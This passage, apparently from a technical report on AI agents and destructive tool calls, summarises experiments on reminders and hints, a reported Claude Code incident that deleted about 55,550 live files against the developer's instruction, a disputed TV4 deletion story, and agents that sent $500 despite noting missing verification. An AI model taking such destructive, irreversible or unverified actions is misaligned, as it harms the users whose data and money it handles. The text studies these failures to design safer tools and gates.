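Zhang suggests that a reminder may work better in each tool's description than once in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a session), but didn't test this. Other results make it doubtful that the tool's description is the best place. In the reservation tasks, the newest models acted in 3–14% of runs when the search result contained a note about other matches, and in 38–81% when the limit was in the tool's description. The wording also differed, since only the note was explicit that other reservations might match. The note also made these models too cautious, since they acted in only 4–13% of runs when there was just one reservation. A count of the matches let them act when there was one reservation and ask when there were several.

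Kovalenko and Redchych tested eight models with and without the Model Context Protocol's read-only, destructive and idempotent hints in the tool descriptions. The hints did not significantly change how many tasks any model completed. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five. For example, they fell from 201 to 193 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and rose from 256 to 301 with Qwen3-8B.

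Most of the eight were small open models, but Haiku 5.5 was also in Zhang's experiment, where reminders helped it a great deal. A likely reason for the difference is that Zhang's reminders were about a loss that would make the agent fail its own task. A destructive hint on a function that deletes files repeats what the name already suggests, and gives no reason to think that this particular deletion is wrong. The models were also not told what to do with the hints.

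For the travel agency, this suggests putting the consequence in the result that the agent reads just before it decides. When it looks up the booking for 14C, the result could show that cancelling now forfeits 60 and that one other booking has the same passenger name. Gates and undoing the action would still require the full description. Nobody has tested this arrangement, and agents might learn to skip such lines if every result contained them.

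Agents rarely ask for permission, regardless of what they read. Kovalenko and Redchych added a scripted user who would answer such requests. Of the test conversations, 712 required a destructive call, and no model completed more than six of these with every destructive call confirmed. The user had usually asked for the action already, which makes this result less alarming.

### Two incidents from autumn 2026

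In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the story from the post, which is no longer online. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to test corrections on copies and leave the originals untouched. The test area contained 614 Windows folders that were links to the live files. When the agent cleaned up, it followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files, when it should have deleted only about 7,300. The deletion also destroyed the stored versions in the local Git repository, so Git could still list thousands of files but not restore them. The agent then told the developer that it had broken something.

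The French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the loss to a cleanup script that the agent wrote, which didn't recognise the links. All of this comes from one person's account. If that account is right, a general description of the delete command would not have helped much, because the damage depended on what these particular folders linked to. A preview that counted the files might have helped, since the total was more than seven times what the agent should have expected.

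The second story is probably not about an AI agent. On 14 October, Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, summarised a report in the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said that a production company had given an AI agent access to a server, where it deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge*. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about AI. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) described the AI claims as disputed the same day. On 19 October, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4 had since investigated and concluded that human error and a failed backup were to blame and that no AI was involved.

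TV4's investigation wasn't independent, but the claim about an agent came from unnamed sources, so the case shouldn't count as evidence about agents. It is still relevant to reversibility, because labelling the deletion "restorable from backup" would have been wrong whether a person or an agent did it. The raw footage survived, so the company can edit the season again, but this delays it into 2027.

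### Missing information and ignored information

The clearest case of missing information is the hidden second customer, where the tool returns one matching account without showing that there are others. Newer models and stricter prompts don't solve this, because nothing the agent reads distinguishes the right account from the wrong one. The tool has to list or count the other matches, or check the customer's details on the server. A better description of the world's current state would prevent the most harm in this case.

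In other cases the information existed but the agent didn't fetch it. Any program that checked for the links in the test area could have seen them, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database could have read the warning about backups. A description stored in a manual may also go unread, so a program needs to look up the relevant facts and give them to the agent, or to a gate, before the call runs.

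The agents that sent $500 after noting the missing verification had all the information they needed. A longer description seems unlikely to help in such cases, but a gate that refuses unverified transfers would. These cases can be hard to tell from forgetfulness. Haiku's trap reads looked like indifference to the rule until a short reminder removed nearly all of them. A developer can check which problem an agent has by running the same task with the consequence stated beside the choice. If the agent still goes ahead, the developer has to enforce the rule.
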